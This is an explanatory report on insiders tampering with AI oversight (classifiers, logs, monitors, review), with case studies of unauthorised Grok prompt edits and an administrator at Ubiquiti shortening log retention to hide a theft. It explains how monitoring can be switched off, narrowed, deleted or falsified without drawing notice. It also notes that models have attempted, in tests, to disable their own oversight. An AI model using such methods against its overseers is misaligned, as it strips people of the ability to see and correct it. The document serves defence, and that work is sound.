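# Insider Tampering with AI Oversight: Physical Access, Case Studies and Tamper-Evident Safeguards

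## What it means for an insider to tamper with AI oversight

Companies that run large AI models use classifiers to screen what users ask and what the models answer, keep logs of the exchanges, run monitors that search the logs for signs of trouble and raise alerts, and employ people to review the alerts. Together, these make up an oversight system, which lets people see what a model is doing and stop it. Oversight tampering means disabling, weakening or falsifying any part of this system without proper approval.

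The people best placed to tamper with AI oversight already work in the building or hold the passwords. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair people. An engineer who left last year still counts, because they still know the systems. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wider definition is more useful for oversight, because a company has to know who could alter a monitor before anyone does, and it can list those people without accusing them of anything.

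### One request and the parts it passes through

A safety classifier (engineers also say "guardrail") is a model or program that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones. If a user asks a chatbot how to grow a particular bacterium, an input classifier checks the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, an output classifier checks the model's answer as well, since a harmless-looking question can draw out a dangerous reply. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of the safeguards it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, describes classifiers that are themselves language models. At launch they dealt only with biological weapons.

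The system then logs the exchange, typically recording the time, the account, the text and the classifiers' results. A monitor searches the log later. Anthropic runs such monitors "offline", after the exchange has ended. They have more time and computing power than the real-time classifiers, so they perform better, but they cannot intervene immediately. The company uses them to estimate how often harmful exchanges get past the classifiers. On its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft looks for patterns across a customer's requests, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.

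When a monitor finds something, it alerts a person, who takes over. At Microsoft, authorised employees may read the flagged text and confirm or correct the classification. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. A model reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's tool use and reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

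Each part of the oversight chain depends on the parts before it. A monitor can search only what is in the log, and a reviewer reads only what the monitor passes on. Tampering near the start of the chain therefore hides activity from every later part. A reviewer with an empty queue cannot easily tell whether there was nothing to flag or the monitor has stopped working.

Many people can change these parts in the normal course of their jobs. Companies divide the work differently, but a typical division looks like this:

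| Part | Ordinary changes | Who can normally make them |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Retraining; adjusting how readily they block; exempting a customer | Safety engineers; engineers who release software |
| Model | New versions; new standing instructions | Research and product engineers |
| Log | What it records, where, and for how long | Engineers who write the logging code; cloud administrators who manage the storage |
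| Monitor and alerts | What the monitor searches for; who receives the alerts | Safety and security engineers; cloud administrators |
| Human review | Guidelines, staffing, which cases come first | Managers; reviewers, who may be employees or contractors |
| Machines, disks, cables, cameras | Repair, replacement, cleaning, moving | Data-centre technicians; building staff; outside contractors |

Executives seldom handle any of this themselves, but they can order others to handle most of it. Much of the equipment may belong to someone else. When a partner company hosts its models, Anthropic requires that partner to have its own audit logs and protections against insiders, acknowledging that the partner's staff hold some of the same powers.

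Most rows of the table concern infrastructure access, the power to change servers, cloud accounts, software settings or stored records. A cloud administrator can have extensive infrastructure access without ever seeing a server. The last row concerns physical access, the ability to reach the rooms, machines, cables or cameras. A technician with no passwords may still be able to unplug a machine, and a software rule about who may edit a log doesn't stop anyone from pulling out a disk.

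### Four kinds of tampering

The most direct way to tamper with oversight is to switch off part of the system, such as a classifier or a camera. Companies sometimes switch parts off for good reasons. For example, Anthropic said in 2025 that it might turn off some of its new protections if a model turned out not to need them.

An insider can also narrow a part of the oversight system, so that it keeps running but covers fewer users, topics or machines. This is harder to notice, because anyone who asks whether the monitor is on will correctly be told that it is. Narrowing, too, can be approved. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions, because legitimate biology overlaps with dangerous biology, and it continues to check that they follow its usage policy. Microsoft lets eligible customers who handle highly confidential data apply for modified abuse monitoring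 if they do not want the company to store their prompts and have staff review them.

Deleting records, or shortening the time a system keeps them, removes evidence of past activity. Every current check may still work, and the loss appears only when an investigator looks for an entry from three months earlier. Privacy rules and storage costs give companies ordinary reasons to delete logs, and Anthropic notes that its own monitoring is subject to limits on retention, but how long to keep records is also a safety decision. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, mentions a major project, under way in May 2026, to improve retention for certain future models for safety reasons.

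The remaining kind is falsification, where the record exists but is untrue. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites the best-known industrial example, Stuxnet. This malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by altering how they ran while operators continued to see normal readings. Falsification can be harder to notice than a gap in the records, which may at least prompt someone to ask questions.

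Falsification has no approved version, but the other three do, which makes them awkward to police. The same change to the same setting may be routine maintenance or tampering, depending on whether someone with the authority to approve it did so. An investigator therefore needs a record of the approval as well as a record of the change.

Two-person control, or dual authorisation, requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. Anthropic described its version, "two-party control", in 2025. An employee who wants access to model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The rule makes it harder for one person, or one stolen account, to act alone, and it produces a record of approval. It protects less if the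 second person approves everything out of habit, and it doesn't protect against actions outside its scope. Anthropic's description covers access to weights. Each company has to decide separately whether changing a monitor's settings also needs a second person.

### How tampering differs from stealing a model

Most public writing on security at AI companies deals with theft of model weights. The standard way to sort such harms in information security is by which of three properties they breach: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted) or availability (systems work when people need them). Weight theft breaches confidentiality, whereas oversight tampering mainly breaches integrity, because the company still has everything it had before but the oversight arrangement it relies on is no longer the one it approved.

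Stealing a large model's weights requires moving a lot of data. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, so an attempt to copy them out should show up as unusual traffic. An insider who changes a setting on a monitor may move almost no data. The change leaves gaps, such as an alert that never arrives or a log with no entries for one group of accounts. These gaps are hard to notice because a well-behaved model produces them too.

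Switching off a monitor can also look like a failure of availability, since the monitor no longer works when people need it. But there is less pressure to restore a safety classifier than a chatbot, because the chatbot keeps running without it, and customers don't complain or stop paying as they would in an outage. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers require extra computation and sometimes block legitimate requests, so customers would probably find the chatbot slightly better without them and are unlikely to report that the false refusals have stopped.

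Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that availability needs little extra attention because outages already cost companies money. Confidentiality has received growing attention, notably in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND that sets out threats and graded defences. They find that nobody has mapped the threats to integrity, defined levels of security for it or given companies concrete guidance on protecting it.

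This is a judgement about published frameworks, not a measurement of company spending. It fits Anthropic's 2025 account well. The company divides insiders into "basic" and "sophisticated" according to whether they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and it treats sophisticated insiders as beyond what its protections at that level were meant to stop. By that test, an administrator who controls the logs but cannot get access to those systems is a basic insider. The label makes sense for theft, but this administrator may be the more serious threat to oversight. The contrast was less sharp by October 2026, when Anthropic's roadmap listed sabotage and manipulation of models, as well as theft, as things its security work must prevent.

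*AI Integrity* is mostly about attacks on the model rather than on its oversight. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage, which makes the model less capable, and subversion, which plants hidden behaviour in it. They divide subversion into systematic political bias, backdoors that a particular phrase sets off, and "secret loyalties", where a model works persistently for someone else's interests. The paper treats logs and real-time monitors chiefly as defences. It comes closest to oversight tampering when it discusses the filters that remove poisoned material from training data, which an attacker might replace or degrade. Its remedies include requiring several people to approve any update and planting known bad samples that a working filter should catch. Planted samples would also work well for testing monitors and classifiers, because a missed sample reveals a fault that a lack of alerts would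 not.

### Leaving a sign

A product can be tamper-resistant, tamper-evident or both. Tamper resistance makes interference difficult, as a safe does. Tamper evidence leaves a sign of interference that a checker can find, though it may not prevent anything. For example, a broken plastic ring on a medicine bottle warns the next person. Resistance is quite effective against outsiders but less so against insiders, because their jobs require access to what is protected. Tamper evidence only helps if somebody checks for it, a point Banerjee makes about damaged model weights. Developers routinely save copies of a model and its test results during training, so sudden damage would be noticeable in a comparison, but he would not be surprised if companies in a hurry skipped that step.

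Much of tamper evidence in computing relies on two mathematical tools, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change at all. One common function, SHA-256, turns any file, from a single word to an entire model, into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. To check a file, a person computes the hash again and compares it with an earlier copy, which must be stored where people able to alter the file cannot reach it. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the data. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly these data. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to regularly compare the models they are serving with reference hashes.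 This is much harder during training because the constantly changing weights leave no fixed reference. Anthropic requires signatures on changes to the code repositories that contain its model weights and security infrastructure. It also reported in October 2026 that it had begun signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and that the signatures had already caught one rare and harmless fault. Neither tool establishes that a record is true, since a person can sign a false statement, and a hash reveals little about entries that no one wrote.

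### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states first among likely attackers on AI integrity, citing their resources, motives and record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment. They consider insiders moderately likely to try. The threat of prosecution deters insiders, but legitimate access and knowledge of the gaps in monitoring make success more feasible for those who do try. Possible motives include ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. They consider terrorist organisations moderately likely to try as well, but less likely than a state to succeed. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals because corrupting a model is less profitable than ransomware or theft. They treat misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a danger of the near future.

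These are the authors' estimates, not counts of incidents, and the authors note that the categories overlap when a state recruits an employee. Insiders might rank higher if the list covered only tampering with oversight, because planting a hidden loyalty in a model takes rare skill, while many ordinary employees have permission to turn off a log. The legal deterrent may also be weaker than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne write that, as far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted.

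Some authors would extend the word "insider" to AI agents. Martin and Mercer replace "person" with "entity" in their definition, and suggest adapting what security staff already do with people, such as checks before granting access and monitoring afterwards. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that AI models qualify because they have authorised access and the capacity to do harm with it. It observes that most US government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover AI models. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, and not any wider part it may play in insider incidents. Apollo Research calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. That seems too strong, because a person can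 fear prison, while Martin and Mercer concede that nobody has settled whether an AI could be accountable in any meaningful sense, or who should answer for it meanwhile. Apollo Research also grants that misbehaviour in a staged test does not show what a model will do at work. Still, the practical case does not depend on the analogy being exact. Apollo Research lists attempts by a model to disable its own oversight among the behaviours that researchers have seen in tests. Anthropic already plans on this basis, and aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

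### Why the public evidence is thin

Nobody knows how often this happens. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk flimsy, for humans as well as AI. Capable insiders hide what they do, the best may never be found, and organisations then mistake the lack of evidence for a lack of insiders. Banerjee describes the same survivorship bias in sabotage between states, where victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to publicise what they did. Oversight tampering is harder still to measure because a successful act may remove the records that would have exposed it.

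A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, enough evidence survives, and a prosecutor, regulator, journalist or the organisation itself chooses to disclose it. Public cases can therefore establish what a person disabled and how others found out, but they cannot show how often tampering happens, and they probably make insiders look clumsier than they are. This selection can affect even the better-supported generalisations. Martin and Mercer report, for instance, that most known human insiders turned harmful after joining their organisation, and that few arrived with hostile intentions. This may well be true of insiders in general, but the record would look the same if the people who arrived with a plan were better at avoiding detection.

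## Grok's instructions changed without review, 2025

In February 2025 and again in May, the AI company xAI said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. Elon Musk founded xAI, which owns the social network X. People can talk to Grok in a private chat or tag its account on X, where it replies publicly.

### What a system prompt does

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages to direct a chatbot's answers, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. When someone asks Grok about a baseball player's salary, the software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question into one text, and the model predicts what should come next. The prompt can set a tone, rule out topics or specify which sources to trust.

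Training adjusts a model's weights, which takes a lot of computing power and, for a large model, usually weeks or months. Editing the prompt changes only the text given to the model with each question, so the edit takes effect at the next question for everyone whose questions pass through that prompt. Removing the added sentence undoes the change just as quickly.

Changing a model's system prompt has less predictable results than changing ordinary program code. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. An instruction about one subject can therefore affect conversations about others.

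The system prompt is also a safeguard. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists system prompts alongside safety training and input and output filters. The company uses system prompts to reinforce its policy of refusing clearly criminal requests and to tell its models not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit the prompt without review can therefore remove a protection as easily as add an opinion.

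### February: an instruction to ignore critics

The February change added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Several X users found the instruction in the prompt, which xAI let users read, and pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on X. He said that an employee had made it thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved.

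Babuschkin said that xAI reverted the change "immediately" once people pointed it out, and that the system was "working as it should". He had a point about the open prompt, because users could read exactly what had changed, which they could not have worked out from a few odd answers. But this check worked only after the instruction had gone live. In the posts that Nolan quotes, Babuschkin gave no time for the edit or the reversal, so it is unclear how long Grok followed the instruction. He also did not say whether any rule at the time required a second person to approve a prompt change.

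### May: the same answer to unrelated questions

The May change was much more noticeable. According to xAI, someone modified the prompt of Grok's public account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. The country's government strongly denies the allegation. One user had asked about the streaming service Max taking back the HBO name. Another, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, had asked about a Toronto Blue Jays player's salary.

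Users and journalists noticed because they could read the replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photograph from a dog show and asking "is this true?", and she got the same material. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), she said that chatbots' answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and "made a mistake", so it came up far more often than intended.

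The replies stopped within a few hours, Platformer reported, and someone deleted many of them. These posts were the main public evidence of what the change had done, although deleting offensive posts is normal. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted an explanation late on Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) appeared at 9:50 that evening, Pacific time, so the explanation came within about 43 hours of the change.

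The company said that it had investigated thoroughly, and that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. It did not say who, why or how, and it did not publish the wording of the change or the time of the reversal. VentureBeat, which printed the statement in full, pointed out most of these omissions. The company did not explicitly say that an employee was responsible, though it promised to stop "xAI employees" from modifying the prompt without review. When a user asked, Grok generated a reply attributing the change to "some rogue employee", but this is not evidence, because a chatbot has no independent knowledge of its developer's investigation. Grok's replies after the change echoed views that Musk had shared on X, which led to speculation about his involvement, but no public evidence identifies the person who made the change.

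### Three promises, and a test in July

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review and comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, which amounts to two-person control. And it would set up a monitoring team, on duty at all hours, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

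Outsiders can check only the first of these with any confidence. The information-security section of xAI's framework, published seven months later, addresses theft through encrypted weights, access controls and monitoring for unauthorised transfers. It does not mention changes to prompts.

In early July 2025 Grok's public account posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had brought back outdated instructions. It did not describe this as an unauthorised change. The update was active for 16 hours, according to xAI's statement as reposted in *Groks instructies*. That is a long time if a team was watching around the clock, although xAI may have noticed the problem well before it found the cause.

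The published prompts were also incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, software developer Simon Willison compared the instructions that xAI blamed for the episode with the history of its prompts on GitHub. One instruction, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", had never appeared there, so text could evidently reach the model without being published. Willison described xAI's process for updating the public collection as manual and "clearly not adequate", and suggested publishing new prompts to GitHub automatically when they go live.

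The remedy did work as promised days later, when xAI changed Grok 4's prompts to fix two more faults and posted the changes on GitHub. One fault was that Grok looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison could read and quote the new lines the same day.

### Have the published prompts stayed current?

Updates then became rare. In autumn 2025 xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompts were last updated on 2 September, and listed 46 open issues and 25 proposed changes awaiting a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, dates the latest update to December 2025. In late May 2026 SourcePulse's tracking page, *grok-prompts*, also put the last change six months earlier and rated the project's responsiveness as "inactive". The Index still says that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, a phrase also used in the Future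 of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

xAI may have left its prompts alone for half a year. That would be surprising, given how often it edited them in July 2025, but an old date on GitHub could mean either that the prompts had not changed or that nobody had updated the published copy. By late April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. xAI also left system prompts out of its framework's list of the kinds of information it "may publish" for transparency.

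In July 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, published the code and prompts of a different product, its coding agent Grok Build, after researchers found that the agent was uploading users' entire code repositories. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reported that a setting on the company's servers had stopped the uploads, and that the company could in theory resume them without updating the program on users' computers. People who read the published code therefore can't be sure how the agent will behave in the future.

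Published system prompts, even when the public record is incomplete, can help outsiders examine both a company's own instructions to its model and changes slipped in by an employee. Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok generated. Her lawyers allege that the system prompt included the words "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI* says that the claim draws on publicly posted instructions. The allegations concern instructions the company chose, not tampering by an employee.

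The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the deployed models of seven of the nine companies it assessed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts and logs the changes, but leaves out descriptions of its models' tools. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls for signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. These reports could give regulators a dated copy to compare with later versions, though regulators would still need to know what prompt the model was receiving at the time.

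### How close this comes to oversight tampering

The May change fits the definition in one respect, because xAI says that someone got around its review. That review is part of an oversight system, since it lets colleagues see a change and stop it before it reaches the model. The February change is less clear, because nobody outside the company knows whether any rule prohibited what the employee did.

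No public evidence shows that anyone disabled a log, a monitor or a safety classifier in either episode. xAI could time the May change to about 3:15 a.m., which suggests that its own records survived. Both changes seem to have been meant to influence what Grok told the public, not to hide what it was doing. They are better described as unauthorised changes to a model, one of which bypassed an oversight control. They still matter for oversight because the missing or bypassed review would have protected no better against someone removing a safety instruction.

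Outsiders caught both changes because they could see the prompt itself in February and the replies in May. If Golbeck is right, the May change was noticed only because its author made a mistake. If the same material had appeared only in answers about South Africa, users might have taken it for the model's usual output on the subject.

It also helped that the May replies were public. In its framework, xAI describes putting Grok on X so that the public can comment, and lists monitoring those comments among its ways of spotting incidents. But it also concedes that most use of AI is private, which limits what outside reports can catch. Far fewer people see the effects of a prompt that applies only to private chats or to one business customer.

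Users cannot see most of the oversight system. They cannot tell whether the company logged a conversation or whether a monitor searched it afterwards, and a team reading Grok's answers could not tell from them either. Readers of Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, likewise cannot tell from an article whether anyone still reviews the edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, reported in August that reviews had stopped four months earlier. Nothing suggests that an insider stopped them improperly.

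A company needs a way to detect changes like these even when the model's answers seem normal. Banerjee and Aarne propose hash comparisons for models. A company could, for instance, also compare the hashes of its system prompts and monitor settings with those of the last versions that reviewers approved. Besides a copy on GitHub, outsiders would need proof of which software is running.

Users also cannot see interference with model training, such as that alleged by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 but confirmed this publicly only in October, after rumours had spread online. It said that the intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, but that its commercial products and its own large language models were unaffected. It also said that claims that the interference had involved more than 8,000 processors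 and cost tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. In November 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The former intern has reportedly denied responsibility. ByteDance alleges sabotage of its research, and there is no suggestion that anyone tampered with the oversight of a deployed model. ByteDance did disclose that it had dismissed the person it held responsible, whereas xAI's statement in May 2025 mentioned no penalty for anyone.

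## An administrator shortens the logs: Ubiquiti, 2020

xAI's own records apparently survived both of the unauthorised changes to Grok. At Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes wireless networking equipment, an administrator went after the records themselves. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp stole data from the company and shortened the time for which it kept some of its logs. He later pleaded guilty to three federal crimes. The case had nothing to do with AI, but it is a well-documented example of one person controlling both a system and the record of its use.

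### From the theft to the sentence

Sharp joined Ubiquiti in August 2018 and became a senior developer. He administered the company's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and storage, and had the highest level of rights over its GitHub account, where it kept its code. His duties included securing its cloud infrastructure, according to SecureWorld (2021), which quotes the indictment at length. Prosecutors call his employer only "Company-1", but Pierson (2021) identified it as Ubiquiti when the FBI arrested Sharp.

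*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2023) is the fullest official account. While interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp used his administrator's access to download gigabytes of confidential data. He hid his internet address with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through its own computers. He also removed evidence by shortening the retention period for some logs, and renamed session files to make co-workers seem responsible.

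Other employees noticed unusual downloads on 28 December, 18 days after the first suspicious access. They assumed that an outsider had broken in, according to *Ubiquiti developer accused of extortion* (2021), Cybrika's copy of a since-deleted news report. Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team handling the breach. In January 2021, while on that team, he wrote to the company as an anonymous attacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and identify a supposed "backdoor" into Ubiquiti's systems. Ubiquiti refused, and he published some of the stolen files.

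FBI agents searched his home in Portland, Oregon, on 24 March 2021. Within days he posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that Ubiquiti had covered up an attack by an outsider. After the stories appeared, Ubiquiti's share price fell about 20% between 30 and 31 March, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion. The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* reported that Ubiquiti fired him soon afterwards. The FBI arrested him on 1 December 2021.

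On 2 February 2023 Sharp pleaded guilty to wire fraud, deliberate damage to a protected computer and lying to the FBI. Prosecutors dropped an extortion charge as part of the deal, as Lee reported in *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal* (2023). The two sides agreed that the sentencing guidelines range was 97 to 121 months. On 10 May 2023 Judge Katherine Polk Failla sentenced him to 72 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

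Sharp's conviction for damaging a computer bears directly on oversight, because prosecutors described the damage as changes to log retention policies and other files. It doesn't settle the legal question that Banerjee and Aarne raised about employees who misuse access they were granted, because Sharp pleaded guilty and the court didn't have to rule on it. But it shows that prosecutors are willing to treat an authorised administrator's change to log retention as a crime, at least when it accompanies a theft.

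### Why the same person often controls the logs

Logs grow constantly, so companies usually have their systems delete entries automatically after a set time, called the retention period. Someone who shortens this period can get rid of entries without deleting them by hand, and the change can pass for housekeeping. According to the indictment, Sharp cut the period for certain AWS logs to one day. DomainTools' *The Call Is Coming From Inside the House*, a summary of a security podcast, dates the last downloads to around 26 December. His colleagues first noticed something two days later, when a log with a one-day limit would no longer have held any record of the downloads.

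One administrator often controls both a system and its logs because this is convenient. Cloud logs are typically stored like any other data, and may be in the same account as the servers they cover. The person who sets up a server also sets up its logging, reads the logs when something breaks and keeps track of storage costs. On a small team, there may be nobody else who understands the setup well enough to take over part of it.

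Separation of duties means dividing this work so that the people who run a system cannot alter the record of what they do there. Last Week in AWS's *Ubiquiti Teaches AWS Security and Crisis Comms Via Counterexample* concluded from the case that whoever holds the most powerful credentials for a company's cloud accounts should not also have access to its audit logs. A company could send copies of its logs to an account that a different team runs. Administrators could still read the entries they need for repairs, but only the other team could change how long the copies are kept. Two-person control, by contrast, would let an administrator make that change with a colleague's approval.

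A cheaper measure is an alert whenever someone changes a retention period. This could have warned Ubiquiti in December, whatever the logs contained. DomainTools suggests such alerts but warns that an administrator with enough access may be able to silence them too, and that alerts about every change by a legitimate account would overwhelm the security team. Sending the alerts to people outside the administrator's control would help prevent silencing. The number of alerts seems a less serious problem for retention periods than for most settings, because companies have little reason to change them often.

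None of this removes the need to trust somebody. The team that keeps the logs could tamper with them or help an administrator do so, although cryptographic methods can make such changes detectable. The main benefit is that this team doesn't run the system, so it has less of its own activity there to hide.

### What identified Sharp

At about 2:16 a.m. on 22 December 2020, the copying of Ubiquiti's code stopped and the internet connection at Sharp's home failed. The connection came back at about 2:54. A minute later the copying resumed without the VPN, so a log recorded his home IP address. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021) quotes an FBI official, Michael Driscoll, who credited "a simple technical glitch" with exposing Sharp. Investigators also found that Sharp had paid for the VPN subscription in July 2020 through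 his own PayPal account. When agents confronted him with this, he said someone else must have used the account.

The main pieces of evidence came from several places, and Sharp had power over some of them:

| Evidence | Who held it | Could Sharp alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Home address on a connection copying code | GitHub, or Ubiquiti through its GitHub account | Perhaps; he had the highest rights over that account |
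| Times of the internet failure at his home | Presumably his internet provider | No |
| Purchase of the VPN subscription | PayPal, and probably the VPN company | No |
| His use of an access key shortly before the intruder used it | Probably Ubiquiti, in its AWS account | Probably |
| The laptop he used for the theft | Sharp, until the FBI seized it | Yes; the indictment alleges that he wiped and reset it |

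Records outside Sharp's reach were an important part of the case, but not clearly the decisive part. The PayPal record showed only that he was one of the VPN company's many customers. The home address tied the theft to his household, but it is not clear that this record was beyond his control, although it concerned a different service from the one whose logs he had shortened.

Some of the AWS records also survived, so prosecutors could state that on 10 December Sharp used his own credentials to reach an access key at about 3:16 a.m., and that the masked intruder connected with the same key two minutes later. The one-day limit applied only to "certain logs", so it may not have covered these, or someone may have kept copies. Slashdot's *Ubiquiti Files Case Against Security Blogger Krebs Over 'False Accusations'* reports that Ubiquiti, in its later lawsuit against the journalist who published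 Sharp's story, said its own investigation had uncovered his misuse of administrator access and it had passed this to the authorities.

The investigation also depended on luck. If Sharp's internet connection had not dropped, prosecutors would still have had the suspicious timing and the VPN purchase. That evidence would have made him a suspect, but he could have argued that an outsider had stolen his credentials, which is roughly what he was already claiming.

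The shortened logs may have done more to keep Ubiquiti from learning what Sharp had accessed. In January 2021 the company told customers that it had no evidence of access to databases holding their data, but that it "cannot be certain that user data has not been exposed". BTW Media points out that customers have trouble trusting a "no evidence" statement when an insider could have altered the logs. It is hard to say how much of Ubiquiti's uncertainty came from Sharp's change, because some of the relevant logs may never have existed.

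### A suspect on the investigating team

Putting Sharp on the team was an understandable mistake. He knew the cloud systems as well as anyone, and the company believed the intruder was an outsider. But the intruder had used internal credentials, so the culprit could have been either an insider or someone who had stolen an employee's password.

A suspect in that position can learn which evidence his colleagues have found and which they have missed. He can offer innocent explanations for odd entries or encourage suspicion of someone else. Encouraging suspicion would have been especially useful to Sharp, because he had already altered session names to point at co-workers. A suspect may also hear how the company plans to answer a ransom demand. Prosecutors have not said publicly that Sharp did all of this, only that he hid his role and sent the demand while he was on the team.

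If an investigation excludes everyone who could have carried out the attack, it may have nobody left who understands the system. A more practical rule is to have someone without administrator rights on the system, perhaps from an outside firm, copy the surviving logs before the investigation starts. The administrators can then answer questions about the evidence without holding it. This is easier if the company recorded before the incident, when nobody was under suspicion, who could change what.

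### The false whistleblower

The security journalist Brian Krebs published Sharp's story on 30 March 2021, calling him "Adam". Sharp said that he had helped respond to the breach and that an outside attacker had gained complete control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. AppleInsider's *Ubiquiti massive data breach 'catastrophically worse' than reported, says whistleblower* reports that he had also written to the European Data Protection Supervisor, claiming that the company's legal department had "silenced and overruled" efforts to protect customers. He told Krebs that Ubiquiti had failed to keep the logs it needed to know whether the attacker had seen customers' data, but did not mention that he had shortened some of those logs himself.

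Ubiquiti sued Krebs for defamation in March 2022. That August, Krebs apologized on his site, saying that his only source was the person prosecutors had indicted, that he no longer trusted that source and that he had removed the articles (Krebs on Security, 2022).

Like Adam, a real whistleblower at a company that had weakened its oversight might be anonymous, have worked on the incident, and say that lawyers had overruled the engineers and that logs were missing. Sharp's deception makes it easy for companies to cast doubt on such a person, and gives journalists a reason to turn away a source whose account they cannot confirm elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many real reports this has discouraged.

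It also made criticism that did not depend on Sharp's honesty easier to dismiss. Last Week in AWS argued that Ubiquiti really had played down the breach. The company's notice to customers referred to systems at a "third party cloud provider", which a casual reader could take to mean that the provider was at fault, and it advised people to change their passwords without requiring them to. Anyone with the notice could check these points, but outsiders could not check the claim about the logs. A protected history of changes to the retention period would have shown whether the company had neglected its logs or Sharp had shortened them.

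### If the logs recorded the use of an AI model

At an AI company, the equivalent target would be the log of users' exchanges with a model. Shortening its retention period could hide a dangerous use of the model or an undetected fault in a classifier. Investigators might need the deleted entries months later to find out how long a newly discovered kind of misuse has been going on.

Sharp copied data to his home and bought a service to hide his internet address, so other companies held traces of what he did. An employee who misuses a model from a desk at work and then shortens the log may leave no record with an internet provider or a payment company. An AI company therefore can't count on outside records existing by chance and would have to arrange for someone else to hold a copy of the log.

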